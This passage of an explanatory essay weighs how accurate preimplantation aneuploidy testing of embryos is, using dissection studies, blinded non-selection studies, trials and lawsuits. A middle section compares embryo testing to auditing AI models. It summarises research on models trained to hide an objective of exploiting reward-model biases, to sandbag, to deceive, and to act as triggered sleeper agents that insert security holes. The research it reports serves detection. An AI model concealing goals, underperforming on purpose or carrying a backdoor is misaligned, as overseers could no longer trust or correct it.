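Bacal and colleagues found 109 studies of these kinds. In 19 of them, laboratories ran the test on cell lines, which are cells with known chromosomes grown in a dish. Some laboratories mixed normal and abnormal cells in set proportions to find the smallest abnormal share they could detect. Testing cell lines is a good check on the chemistry and the software, but it can't reveal the sampling errors that come from judging a mosaic embryo by a few of its cells, because the laboratory already knows which cells are in the sample.

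The 40 dissection studies used embryos that couples had donated. On average, they confirmed 89.2% of aneuploid results and 94.2% of euploid ones. They confirmed only 52.8% of mosaic results, even though the review counted a mosaic result as correct if the rest of the embryo was either mosaic or aneuploid.

Studies differ widely around these averages. For aneuploid results, the 95% confidence interval for the average is 83% to 94%, but the prediction interval, the range where a new study's result would probably fall, is 42% to 100%. The prediction interval is 86% to 99% for euploid results and 12% to 92% for mosaic ones. A patient sends her embryos to one laboratory, so she should give the wide interval for aneuploid results more weight than the reassuring average.

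The 89.2% may also overstate how reliable a flag is in ordinary use, as Bacal and colleagues warn, because the sample contained so many defective embryos. Most of the donated embryos had already tested aneuploid or mosaic, or were too poor in quality to transfer. A few studies were biased in the other direction because they took biopsies on day three and then waited for the embryos to become blastocysts. By then, many of the aneuploid ones had stopped growing and dropped out of the comparison.

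The most reassuring figure in the review, from pregnancies after the transfer of a euploid embryo, is a misdiagnosis rate of 0.2% (confidence interval 0 to 0.7%). This rate is known mistakes divided by embryos transferred, but researchers could not have found a mistake after most transfers. Across 42 studies, doctors transferred 20,196 embryos, which led to 10,641 pregnancies. Researchers had a genetic test or a proper physical examination to compare with the original result in only 1,367 of those pregnancies. If the 0.2% applied to all the transfers, there would be about 40 known mistakes, or 3% of the pregnancies checked.

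Neither percentage is the true error rate. The 0.2% is calculated as if every unchecked embryo's result were correct, while the 3% comes from a group that may include too many miscarriages. One study in the review found errors in 13% to 23% of pregnancies that ended in loss, compared with 0.1% to 0.4% of those that ended in a live birth. Most aneuploid pregnancies miscarry, so checking mainly healthy babies is likely to miss the test's mistakes. Bacal and colleagues say that the known cases may be only the "tip of the iceberg".

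The low figure is still useful to a patient who wants to know how likely her baby is to have an undetected chromosome disorder. It is much less useful for estimating how many of her failed transfers were due to aneuploid embryos that passed the test. None of these pregnancies came from embryos flagged as abnormal, so they provide no information about false positives.

### Transferring embryos without looking at the result

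The direct way to find false positives is to transfer flagged embryos and see whether any become babies. But doctors can hardly ask patients to accept an embryo they believe will fail when a better one is available. A non-selection study avoids this problem by withholding the test result from everyone, including the doctors, until the outcome is known.

Ashley Tiegs and colleagues published the best-known study of this kind in 2021. Tiegs explains the procedure in ASRM's *Accuracy of Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Aneuploidies*, a recorded discussion between the researchers and outside experts. Embryologists took a biopsy from every usable blastocyst and stored the cells without analysing them. The clinic then chose one embryo by appearance, as it would have without genetic testing, and transferred it. The laboratory ran the test only after the transfer had succeeded or failed. A patient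 whose first transfer failed could have a second in the study, so 402 patients had 484 transfers.

The test later classed 102 of the transferred embryos as aneuploid. About 40% of those produced a positive pregnancy test and about 20% a pregnancy that doctors could confirm, but none led to a delivery, compared with 64.7% of the embryos that tested euploid. Researchers examined tissue from the failed aneuploid pregnancies and found the same chromosome error that the biopsy had shown.

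A randomised trial could not have produced this evidence, because it compares patients who have the test with patients who don't, and the clinic never transfers the embryos that the test flags.

None of the 102 flagged embryos led to a birth, but the true birth rate could still be above zero. Tiegs gave a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 2.4%. The rule of three puts the upper limit at 2.9%, and an exact two-sided interval puts it at 3.6%. The result is therefore consistent with about one flagged embryo in 30 being able to become a baby.

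The share of flags that are wrong about the chromosomes could be somewhat higher. Suppose the laboratory flags a euploid embryo by mistake. It still has only about a 65% chance of becoming a baby, so roughly one such mistake in three would look like a correct flag. To allow for this, divide the upper limit by the success rate:

0.036 ÷ 0.647 ≈ 0.055

Up to about 5.5% of the aneuploid results could therefore have been wrong without contradicting the study.

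That is still far better than the illustrative test with 90% sensitivity and specificity. If such a test had flagged 102 of 484 embryos, about 42 of the flags would have been false, and about 27 of those 42 embryos should have become babies. The average from the dissection studies doesn't fit well either. If 10.8% of the 102 flags had been wrong, there should have been about seven births, and the chance of seeing none would have been less than one in 1,000. Either this laboratory was better than average or the dissection studies counted a different mixture of abnormalities, and probably both are true.

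An earlier non-selection study by some of the same researchers had a less tidy result. According to Bacal and colleagues, four of 99 embryos that tested aneuploid became babies. Embryologists had sampled three of the four as blastocysts and one on day three. Richard Scott, who worked on both studies, estimates in the ASRM discussion that the older test's error rate was at least 7% or 8%, because some wrongly flagged embryos would have failed anyway. Taken together, the studies found four births from 201 flagged embryos, or 2%. (The review gives two pooled percentages for them that can't both be right, so the counts are a better guide.)

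The newer study also tested only one laboratory's method, and most of the embryos came from two fertility programmes. It excluded women with repeated miscarriages or signs that they would produce few eggs. Choosing the best-looking embryo each time probably made the result stronger, because a healthy appearance is some evidence that an embryo can develop, yet even these aneuploid embryos failed. Other laboratories can't assume that the figure applies to their own tests. One of the researchers said that five laboratories might give five different answers for samples from the same embryo.

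The researcher also said that their laboratory finds aneuploidy in less than 20% of embryos from the youngest patients, while some other laboratories report 40% or 50%. Suppose two laboratories test similar embryos, and one correctly finds that 20% are aneuploid while the other reports 45%. Then at least 25 of every 45 embryos the second laboratory flags as aneuploid (56%) are flagged wrongly. In practice, the laboratories' patients and the quality of their biopsies may differ. But Bacal and colleagues describe a comparison of four large testing companies in which the one that called the most embryos euploid also had the highest live-birth rate. If its test had simply been missing more aneuploid embryos, its live-birth rate should have been lower.

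Even a perfect study of this kind answers a slightly different question from dissection. Many aneuploid embryos fail to implant and nobody can check them afterwards, so *Evidence-Based Reporting in Preimplantation Genetic Testing (PGT)* treats the positive predictive value mainly as the chance that an embryo with an aneuploid result will fail to develop. By that standard, unless the researchers made an exception, a baby born with Down syndrome would count against the test even though it had read the chromosomes correctly.

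### A missing chromosome and a missing piece

An embryo may be labelled "aneuploid" because it has a whole chromosome too many or too few, or because it has gained or lost only a segment of one. The 102 embryos in the study by Tiegs and colleagues had whole-chromosome errors. Many clinics have also discarded embryos with segmental errors, for which the test is much less reliable.

*Assessing the Viability of Segmental Aneuploid Embryos* (Cheng, Shih and colleagues, 2025) compared the original biopsy with the inner cells of 175 blastocysts. Eighty-nine couples at a hospital in Taiwan had donated the embryos after finishing treatment or because the embryos were abnormal.

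| Original biopsy | Embryos | Inner cells were euploid |
|---|---|---|
| Euploid | 13 | 11 (85%) |
| Whole-chromosome aneuploid | 52 | 0 |
| Segmental aneuploid | 36 | 7 (19%) |
| Segmental mosaic | 60 | 38 (63%) |

(The other 14 embryos were mosaic for whole chromosomes.)

None of the 52 whole-chromosome results was a false alarm, so by the rule of three, fewer than about 6% of such results are false. About one in five segmental results was a false alarm. In another 18 of the 36 embryos with segmental results, the inner cells were mosaic, and only 9 had a full segmental error like the one in the biopsy. A laboratory that reports both kinds of result as "aneuploid" therefore combines very reliable results with unreliable ones, which may explain some of the variation between the earlier dissection studies.

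A segmental result can be wrong because the error arose after fertilisation and affected only the sampled patch, or because the machine misread a normal cell. Cells copy their DNA before they divide, and some stretches are finished before others, so a cell sampled partway through copying can look as if it has gained a segment. A segmental error is more likely to be real if a parent carries rearranged chromosomes. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest checking the parents' chromosomes before giving up on such an embryo, and in some cases taking another biopsy.

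The study is less informative about false negatives. Two of the 13 euploid biopsies came from embryos whose inner cells were not euploid, but with so few embryos the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 45%. Couples don't often donate embryos that have passed, because they want to use or keep them.

The inner cells of seven segmental embryos looked normal, but nobody knows whether those embryos would have become babies. Other evidence suggests that some segmental embryos can. Kate Devine, one of the outside experts in the ASRM discussion, pointed out that the study would have had 29 fewer births if the clinics had discarded embryos with mosaic or segmental results. Although the study found no births from whole-chromosome aneuploid embryos, those 29 births are a reason not to discard every embryo that a laboratory calls abnormal.

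### The dispute over accuracy

Norbert Gleicher and colleagues, among the test's most persistent critics, suggested in 2016 that as many as 55% of positive results might be false. According to Bacal and colleagues, a later study by the same group put the figure at 14.3%, from a very small sample. The critics' most striking evidence comes from patients who had no better embryo and knowingly chose one that had tested aneuploid. Two studies in the review describe 30 such transfers, which led to 15 pregnancies and five healthy births.

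Five births in 30 is 17%, far more than expected from the non-selection studies. Even one healthy baby from an embryo that a clinic would have thrown away proves that false positives happen, but we can't tell from these births how common they are, because the patients and embryos were not a random sample. The studies also included results from different laboratories and older methods, some of which could barely detect mosaicism.

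Defenders of the test say that critics mix up different kinds of embryo. Leigh, Scott and colleagues (2026), in *Report of the PGDIS Task Group on the status of PGT-A*, examine 32 "abnormal" transfers that led to five births. Three of the babies came from embryos that had tested mosaic, and a fourth came from an embryo with an unusual chromosome structure. The fifth was born with the extra segment that the test had predicted. None of the five is a clear case of a normal baby from an embryo with a whole-chromosome error.

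Leigh and colleagues also report that when laboratories call an embryo euploid or aneuploid, more than 98% of whole-embryo analyses agree. Bacal and colleagues' averages are lower, particularly for aneuploid results, and their prediction interval shows how much worse a single study can be. The 98% figure seems fair for good laboratories reporting whole-chromosome errors, and Cheng and colleagues' findings fit it, but it would not be fair for all the results that patients have been told are abnormal.

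Many of the people who know the test best have a stake in it. Scott, a co-author of the 2026 report, also worked on the non-selection studies. In *Preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy* (2020), Marin, Xu and Treff reviewed 26 papers that retested embryos. All three worked at Genomic Prediction, which sells embryo tests. Leigh and colleagues reply that clinics also earn money from failed transfers, so a clinic that avoids testing has a financial interest too. These interests don't prove either side wrong, but they are a good reason to prefer studies in which the laboratory couldn't know the outcome or influence the choice of embryo.

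In 2024, patients in the United States began filing class actions over how companies had advertised the test. The *Cruz v Progenesis complaint* (2024) says that each plaintiff spent thousands of dollars on it because of false and misleading promotion. Berger Montague, a law firm representing the patients, lists similar suits against CooperGenomics, Reproductive Genetic Innovations and Natera. The complaints allege that the companies promised higher success rates and fewer miscarriages without reliable evidence.

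Lawsuits over these tests have had mixed results so far. A Delaware judge dismissed a suit against Ovation Fertility in September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Ovation Fertility Defeats Deceptive Genetic Test Marketing Suit* (2025) explains that the plaintiffs had not claimed that they failed to become pregnant, miscarried or had a medically compromised pregnancy. In February 2026 an Illinois judge let most of another case go ahead (Mealey's, *Judge Says Case Alleging Misrepresentations About Genetic Testing Can Move Forward*, 2026). The defendant is probably Reproductive Genetic Innovations, the company that Berger Montague lists in that court. New suits followed against Genomic Prediction in March (*PGT-A Lawsuit Claims ‘Experimental,’ ‘Unproven’ Genetic Testing Falsely Touted as Accurate*, 2026) and against Natera in June (Curley, *IVF Patients Say Natera Profited Off Ineffective Embryo Tests*,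 2026).

A federal judge in Colorado dismissed a lawsuit over allegedly faulty embryo tests because the women who sued lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim, as Mealey's reported in *Colorado Federal Judge Agrees To Dismiss Suit Alleging Embryo Tests Were Faulty* (2026). None of them had claimed that her own test was inaccurate or had caused a miscarriage or failed pregnancy, according to Law360's *Fertility Chain Beats Suit Alleging Bogus Embryo Test Claims*. But a woman whose clinic discarded her embryo usually cannot find out whether the test was wrong. The women asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that the ruling requires proof that is "scientifically and practically impossible" to provide (motion quoted in *Women Ask Judge To Reconsider Order Dismissing Suit Alleging Faulty Embryo Tests*, 2026).

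*Company Urges Court To Reject Bid To Revive PGT-A False Advertising Class* (2026) reports that the company opposed the request in August 2026. The judge had dismissed the case without prejudice, which normally leaves plaintiffs free to file again. Berger Montague still lists its 2024 cases as pending. The two dismissals concerned whether the patients could show an injury, and the Illinois ruling only allowed a case to continue, so none of these rulings determines how accurate the test is.

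### Planting faults in AI models

AI developers can make something like a cell line of known type by training a fault into a model. They then give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and see whether the auditors find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train models with a reward model, a second AI system that scores the first model's answers. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about the supposed biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit those biases. For example, the documents claimed that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, and the model learned to add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

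Four teams then investigated the model, and three of them found the hidden objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, without access to its internals or training data. Three out of four is encouraging, but with such a small sample the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. All four teams studied the same model, so the result is weak evidence about other faults. When Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI agent, it found the cause in 13% of its attempts. Combining the findings of many attempts raised the success rate to 42%.

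*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, covers a wider range of faults, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. Asking a model directly doesn't reveal its behaviour. An AI agent investigates each model with various tools and has to identify the behaviour. The agent did best with tools that used other AI models to generate a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own didn't help the agent much, because it failed to use them well or to draw the right conclusion.

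A benchmark of only faulty models can measure sensitivity but not specificity. Even if an auditor found the fault in all 56, we wouldn't know how often it flags sound models. By the rule of three, the auditor would have to examine about 60 sound models without flagging any to show that its false-alarm rate is below 5%.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at AISI tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. One team prepared five models, some sound and some that underperformed in certain conditions, and another team tried to tell them apart but could not do so reliably. Training a suspect model briefly on correct answers did bring out hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the sound models too, so an auditor who treated any improvement as proof of sandbagging would have made false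 accusations.

Some detectors judge single answers instead of whole models. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activity. With the cut-off set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat answers, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive ones in staged situations. These rates describe single answers, so they can't be used directly to accept or reject a model. An honest model that gives 1,000 answers would still produce about ten flags, and if the developer rejected every model with at least one flag, practically no model would pass.

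### Planted and natural faults

These rates apply to real faults only as far as the planted faults resemble them. Developers usually plant a fault with a short, concentrated burst of extra training, whereas a natural fault may develop gradually through ordinary training, mixed up with useful abilities. The planted fault may therefore leave a clearer trace inside the model, just as a tube of identical cells gives a clearer reading than a biopsy from a mosaic embryo.

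Researchers at Anthropic trained models known as sleeper agents to behave well until they saw a trigger, such as a date, and then to do something harmful, such as inserting a security hole into a program. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues found that a very simple probe could predict almost perfectly when such a model was about to misbehave. They cautioned that the way they had planted the behaviour might have made it unusually easy to detect, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might be different.

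*AuditBench* provides direct evidence that the method of planting a behaviour affects how easily auditors find it. Auditors found a behaviour more easily when researchers had planted it with invented documents than when they had trained the model on examples of it. Further training against confessing made the models even harder to audit. If detection varies this much between methods of planting the same behaviours, it is hard to apply a single detection rate to a fault that nobody planted.

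Researchers can also plant only the faults they have thought of, and they probably wouldn't have thought to include ChatGPT's "calculator hacking" in a benchmark. Planted faults are more useful for ruling out a test than for showing that it works. If a test misses crude, deliberate faults, there is little reason to trust it with subtle ones, which it may miss even if it catches the crude ones.

A laboratory can count the chromosomes in a cell line, but a "clean" AI model in such an experiment is usually just one in which nobody planted a fault. It may still have natural faults. If an auditor reports that a clean model flatters its users, the report may count as a false positive even though the auditor is right.

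Misalignment also has no defining measurement comparable to an embryo's chromosome count. A model that gives a false answer might be lying, guessing or mistaken, and its output could be the same in each case. Developers may disagree about whether a model that deceives one user in a million is defective. People may also agree about what a model did but disagree about whether it should have done it. Researchers can reduce the problem by testing for a narrow, observable fault, such as a model claiming to have run a program that it never ran. But a low error rate for that fault doesn't establish a low error rate for misalignment in general.

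### Could anyone run a non-selection study of AI models?

In the AI equivalent, the developer would run the alignment test on a set of finished models and seal the results. It would then choose models for release on other grounds, such as coding ability, and record how they behaved in use. No one would open the test results until that was done. Any flagged models that had behaved well would be false positives.

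Tiegs and colleagues could do this because choosing an embryo by appearance was already normal care, and an aneuploid embryo usually fails to implant or miscarries early. These losses are painful, but they fall on patients who agreed to take part. A model that helps someone make a weapon or sabotages its assigned work can harm people who never agreed to the risk. No responsible developer could run a similar study for serious faults, because matching the study's 102 flagged embryos would mean releasing about 100 models that the developer's own test would have rejected.

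A study that releases flagged models might be acceptable for milder faults, such as overconfidence or excessive flattery, where a bad release would be a nuisance and the developer could withdraw the model. Developers could also let flagged models do realistic work in a closed system, with people checking everything before it has any effect. This is safer, but the closed system is itself another test, and a model may behave differently there than in open use.

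An easier option is to apply new tests to old models. Tiegs and colleagues analysed stored biopsies after the outcome was known, and AI developers can similarly test saved copies of models that the public has already used. The new test can't have influenced the decision to release them, and the people running it need not know which models caused problems. The weakness is that this method leaves out candidates that earlier tests had kept from release. The follow-up of euploid pregnancies has the same limit, as does OpenAI's comparison of simulated and real ChatGPT conversations, which could check forecasts only for models that the company released.

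Dissecting an embryo destroys it, but researchers can copy a rejected AI model, examine one copy, retrain another, and return to the original years later with better tools. They can't observe what would have happened if millions of people had used the model, but if they keep it, they may eventually find out whether it had the fault that led them to reject it.

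## What is lost when sound candidates are discarded

A test can help a clinic choose which embryos to transfer first, which may spare a patient failed transfers, miscarriages and months of waiting. But it can't add sound embryos to a batch, so if she would eventually have transferred every embryo anyway, even a perfect test leaves her overall chance of a baby about the same. An imperfect test can lower that chance, because the clinic discards some embryos that would have led to a baby.

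Suppose a woman has four embryos, two sound and two defective. A sound embryo has a 60% chance of becoming a baby when transferred, and a defective one has no chance. The clinic transfers them one at a time, in random order, until she has a baby or runs out. She ends up without a baby only if both sound embryos fail, so her chance of having one is 1 − 0.4² = 84%. Now suppose the clinic first tests the embryos and discards any flagged as defective. The test catches both defective embryos but wrongly flags each sound one 10% of the time. Each sound embryo's chance of becoming a baby falls to 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%, and the woman's chance of having a baby falls to 1 − 0.46², or about 79%.

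| | No test | Perfect test | Test that wrongly discards 10% of sound embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transfers that lead to a baby | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Average number of transfers | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Chance of a baby in the end | 84% | 84% | 79% |

The imperfect test looks as good as the perfect one in the first two rows. The loss appears only in the last row, and researchers can detect it only by following women through all their transfers.

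The example assumes that the biopsy does no harm, that every embryo survives freezing, and that no patient stops treatment early. Much of the argument over PGT-A is about how far real treatment departs from those assumptions.

### What the trials found

The trial that did the most to discredit FISH screening, published in 2007, was double-blind and included 408 women aged 35 to 41, an age at which doctors expected screening to help. Each woman could have up to three cycles of IVF, either with FISH on a cell from each three-day-old embryo or without screening. In the screened group, 49 of 206 women (24%) had a baby, compared with 71 of 202 (35%) in the unscreened group. Screening therefore seemed to prevent about one birth in three (95% confidence interval one in 12 to one in two).

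Supporters of screening blamed the embryologists' biopsy technique. ASRM cites evidence that removing a cell from a three-day embryo makes it less likely to implant and reach delivery. The trial can't separate that damage from the effect of misread chromosomes, because only the screened embryos lost a cell. The cause made no difference to the patients, but it matters for judging newer tests, because a blastocyst biopsy probably does less harm. Technique can't fully explain FISH's poor results, though, since all but one of the randomised trials of FISH failed to show a benefit.

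Yan, Qin and colleagues (2021) ran the largest trial of the newer method, at 14 fertility centres in China. They recruited 1,212 women aged 20 to 37 who had at least three good-looking blastocysts. In one group, laboratories sequenced cells from three blastocysts per woman, and doctors transferred only the euploid ones. In the other, doctors transferred up to three blastocysts per woman, the best-looking first. Doctors used only frozen embryos and normally transferred one at a time. The researchers counted births from up to three transfers within a year.

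| | Tested | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 606 | 606 |
| Women who had a baby | 468 (77.2%) | 496 (81.8%) |
| Pregnancy losses | 46 (8.7% of pregnancies) | 72 (12.6% of pregnancies) |
| Second and third transfers | 124 | 241 |

Testing prevented 26 pregnancy losses and halved the number of repeat transfers, but 28 fewer women had a baby. Women who did have a baby waited about as long in both groups. The confidence interval for the difference in births runs from 9.2 percentage points fewer with testing to almost no difference. The researchers designed the trial to check that ordinary IVF was not much worse than testing. The results clearly showed that it was not, but they are weaker evidence that testing reduced births.

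The STAR trial, which ASRM reviews, followed 661 women aged 25 to 40 with at least two blastocysts, at 34 clinics, through one transfer each. Of the women assigned to testing, 41.8% had a pregnancy that continued to 20 weeks, compared with 43.5% of those whose doctors chose embryos by appearance. As the example above shows, counting only the first transfer is the comparison most favorable to testing, yet the pregnancy rate was still no higher in the group assigned to it.

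The European trial tested polar bodies, two tiny cells that an egg sheds as it divides, so it did not have to touch the embryo. Polar bodies reveal errors in the egg but not errors from the sperm or from later cell divisions. ESHRE's *Chromosomal screening of oocytes before embryo transfer in assisted reproduction* (2018), a press release from the European fertility society, reports no difference in live births among 396 women aged 36 to 40. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that the tested women had fewer procedures and fewer miscarriages, which might persuade some couples to choose testing. But according to *An economic analysis of preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy*, testing raised the cost per live birth and was cost-effective in at most 1.9% of the simulated samples.

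### Why a lower birth rate doesn't reveal the error rate

The Chinese trial's results (82% without testing, 77% with it) are close to those in the two-embryo example (84% and 79%). The gap in the trial could mean that the laboratories wrongly discarded about 10% of sound embryos or that the biopsy itself harmed them. In the example, a perfectly accurate test would give the same 79% if the biopsy lowered each sound embryo's chance from 60% to 54%, so counting births can't show which explanation is right. Yan and colleagues suggest both, since only the tested group had biopsies.

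The rule about mosaic embryos could also account for much of the gap. The laboratories classed 211 of the 1,809 tested embryos as mosaic, about 0.35 per woman, and the trial's protocol excluded them from transfer. The 138 women in the tested group who had no baby would have had about 48 mosaic embryos between them if they had the average number. Yan and colleagues cite studies in which 30% to 47% of mosaic embryos led to a birth, so transferring those 48 might have produced another 14 to 23 babies. The rule could therefore explain at least half of the missing 28 even if the laboratories misread no chromosomes.

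The trial also counted only three embryos per woman, although the women had about seven good ones each. When the researchers included every other transfer and conception within the year, the order reversed, and 85.3% of the tested group had a baby compared with 82.5% of the untested group. They did this analysis after seeing the results, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, it suggests that a woman with several embryos in the freezer can make up for a wrongly discarded one, which is harder for a woman with only two.

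ASRM describes a study that estimated the losses more directly. Researchers ran PGT-A on stored DNA from embryos that had originally had only a single-gene test and had become 76 healthy babies. About one in six samples came back as mosaic or aneuploid. If a clinic had discarded embryos with those results, about one in six of these babies would not have been born. The real share may be lower, however, because the DNA was two to three years old and the laboratory had copied it by a method that may not suit PGT-A.

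### Births per transfer and births per woman

Clinics and companies often report the share of transfers that lead to a baby. That figure leaves out women who had no embryo to transfer, and testing increases their number. In the STAR trial, 56 of the 330 women in the testing group had no transfer that counted toward the per-transfer results, compared with 18 of 331 in the other group. The success rate per transfer was slightly higher with testing, at 50% against 46%, but the rate per woman was slightly lower.

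*Conflicting Conclusions in PGT-A* (Pasotti, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies to see how much the way births are counted affects the results. In studies that counted births per transfer, the rate for women who used testing was 1.21 times the rate for those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.40). In studies that counted births per cycle started or per egg collection, the ratio was 1.04 (0.91 to 1.18), which is consistent with no effect.

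The two ratios come from different sets of studies, so some of the gap between them could reflect different patients. The review also includes only 356 of the 661 women in the STAR trial. A cleaner comparison counts the same births both ways, as the same Brazilian group did in a companion review of clinic records. Franco, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows no consensus on PGT-A effectiveness depending on outcome denominator*, give these figures from the Latin American registry for 2020 to 2022:

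| | With PGT-A | Without PGT-A |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 6,589 | 9,245 |
| Births per transfer | 41% | 34% |
| Births per cycle started | 17% | 24% |

The women chose whether to have the test, and those who had it may have been older or harder to treat, so the 17% doesn't prove that testing reduced births. But the patients don't change between the second row and the third, so the reversal is due entirely to the change in denominator.

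Even when similar patients are compared, testing can raise the birth rate per transfer but lower it per egg collection. *Exploring the efficacy and beneficial population of preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy*, a Chinese study of more than 14,000 egg collections, compared matched groups. With testing, 51.2% of transfers led to a birth, compared with 33.6% without, but the share of egg collections that led to a birth was 27.5% with testing and 31.1% without. No embryo was fit for transfer in 42.7% of cycles with testing, compared with 22.5% without.

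The distortion is worst for women who have only one blastocyst. With no other embryo to choose, testing can spare a woman a transfer that would have failed, but it can't improve her chance of a baby from that embryo. Kahraman, Duzguner and colleagues (2022), in *What to advise to patients with only one good quality blastocyst*, nevertheless estimated that live birth was more than three times as likely with testing. They compared 938 untested transfers with the 225 transfers that remained from 1,126 tested cycles. Even if all 225 had produced a baby, only 20% of the tested cycles would have ended in a birth.

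In *Hidden in plain sight* (2020), Paulson accuses companies that market PGT-A of hiding losses in this way. Paulson argues that they present the test as a mature technology with very few errors, and that even their own marketing figures show substantial losses of embryos that could have implanted.

National figures for 2019, quoted by ASRM, illustrate this calculation. Among women under 35, 62.7% of tested embryos implanted, compared with 54% of untested ones. If the test removed only embryos that could not implant, 100 embryos would produce 54 implantations with or without it, and 86 would have to pass for the tested rate to be 62.7% (54 ÷ 0.627). In the trial by Yan and colleagues, where the women averaged 29 years, only about 70% passed. Seventy embryos at 62.7% would produce about 44 implantations, ten fewer than without testing.

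Ten is only a rough figure, because it combines American implantation rates with a Chinese pass rate, and women who pay for testing differ from those who don't. Clinics also transfer the most promising embryos first, so neither rate describes an average embryo. The check is still useful for reading any clinic's advertisement. A reader can multiply the success rate per tested embryo by the share of embryos that pass, then compare the result with the success rate of untested embryos.

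### When researchers stop counting

The length of a study also matters. In *Towards a better understanding of preimplantation genetic screening for aneuploidy*, Scriven (2017) simulated 1,000 women under 40 going through a full cycle of IVF. Each woman was assigned a number of embryos, with chance determining which would test aneuploid and which would become babies. Her embryos were then transferred one by one until she had a baby or none were left. Scriven took the error rate from the earlier of the two non-selection studies and compared no testing, discarding the embryos that tested aneuploid, and transferring those embryos last.

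| Women with a baby after | No test | Flagged embryos discarded | Flagged embryos transferred last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transfer | 24.4% | 33.5% | 33.6% |
| Two transfers | 41.4% | 50.9% | 51.2% |
| Four transfers | 59.4% | 61.7% | 63.2% |
| All transfers | 64.8% | 63.3% | 64.8% |

A trial would show a large benefit from testing if it stopped after one transfer, and still a small benefit if it stopped after four. The untested women overtake the tested women at the sixth transfer, because they have embryos left to use and the tested women mostly don't. After four transfers, 102 of the 1,000 untested women still had embryos and no baby, compared with 22 of those whose clinic discarded flagged embryos.

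The loss of 15 births in 1,000 women is small. In the simulation, discarding flagged embryos also cut transfers from 2,204 to 1,560 and miscarriages from 56 to 37. At British prices of about £3,000 per test, each miscarriage avoided cost £81,013. Transferring flagged embryos last lost no births, but it prevented only 10 miscarriages and cost more, because patients who had no success with their other embryos still had the flagged ones transferred, and these were likely to fail.

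Scriven also simulated a perfect test that picked out only viable embryos. It raised the number of women with a baby from 648 to 652. The four additional women had babies from embryos that would otherwise have died in the freezer while worse ones were transferred first. No better test could have raised the rate for these virtual women above 65.2%.

The simulated loss would be smaller with the newer non-selection study's result, and it would probably be larger for clinics that also discard mosaic embryos. *Preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy (PGT-A) vs. morphology-based blastocyst selection for transfer* models Israel's public health system. In its model, testing always led to fewer births because mosaic embryos were never transferred. Some clinics do transfer them, so the researchers warn against reading the result as proof that testing harms anyone's chances.

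### Why testing may still be worthwhile

Defenders of PGT-A reply that a birth rate after many transfers leaves out what patients go through before a birth, as Progress Educational Trust's *PGT-A in young good prognosis populations* argues. A failed transfer can be devastating, and it can make patients want two embryos transferred next time, which risks twins. ASRM describes a trial in which doctors transferred either one tested embryo or two untested ones. The pregnancy rates were similar, at 61% and 65%, but about half of the pregnancies in the two-embryo group were multiple, compared with none in the single-embryo group. A clinic could also avoid twins by transferring untested embryos one at a time, as in the Chinese trial, but the patient would have to accept more failed transfers.

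They also object to the trials. *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Aneuploidy Versus Morphological Selection in Women Aged 35–42* (Beebeejaun, Bakalova and colleagues, 2025) lists three objections to the Chinese trial: the women were too young to have many aneuploid embryos, the laboratories tested only three embryos per woman when a clinic would normally test all of them, and the doctors left out mosaic embryos that some clinics would use. All three are fair, and the first is the most important. At 29, most embryos are euploid and a random choice is usually a good one, whereas a 41-year-old patient without testing may face four or five failures before she reaches a sound embryo.

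Couples may stop treatment before a sound embryo is transferred, because they run out of money or can't face another miscarriage. A woman of 41 who spends a year on transfers that can't succeed will also have worse eggs if she needs another collection. In Scriven's simulation, 95% of the women who ended up without a baby had finished treatment within 10 months if the clinic discarded flagged embryos, compared with 16 months if it didn't test. Testing could therefore raise the number of births among older women, without adding any sound embryos, by getting to the sound ones before the patient stops.

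The evidence that testing embryos raises the chance of having a baby is suggestive but thin. In a pilot trial at a London clinic, Beebeejaun and colleagues assigned 100 women aged 35 to 42 to have their embryos tested or selected by appearance. After up to three transfers, 36 of the 50 women in the testing group had a baby (72%), compared with 26 of the 50 in the other group (52%). After adjustment for age, weight and other differences, the confidence interval included no effect, and the trial was mainly meant to show whether a larger one was feasible.

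Much of such an advantage can fade, as it did in an earlier trial of women aged 38 to 41 that ASRM reviews. At first, 36% of the women whose embryos were tested had a baby, compared with 22% of the others. Once the researchers added six months of frozen transfers, the figures were 37% and 33%, a difference that could be due to chance. The women whose embryos were tested still had far fewer miscarriages (2.7% against 39%), and those who had a baby took about half as long to become pregnant.

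The largest study, *Success rates with preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy in good prognosis patients* (2025), used American records of 56,469 egg collections. It counted all the births from each collection and adjusted for differences between patients. Compared with no testing, women who used the test were 4% less likely to have a baby if they were under 35, 4% more likely at 35 to 37, and 14% more likely at 38 to 40. This pattern would be expected if older patients often stop early. But the study selected women who went on to have a blastocyst transferred. If that left out women whose embryos were all flagged, it would make the test look better than it is, especially in the oldest group, where it is common for every embryo to test as aneuploid.

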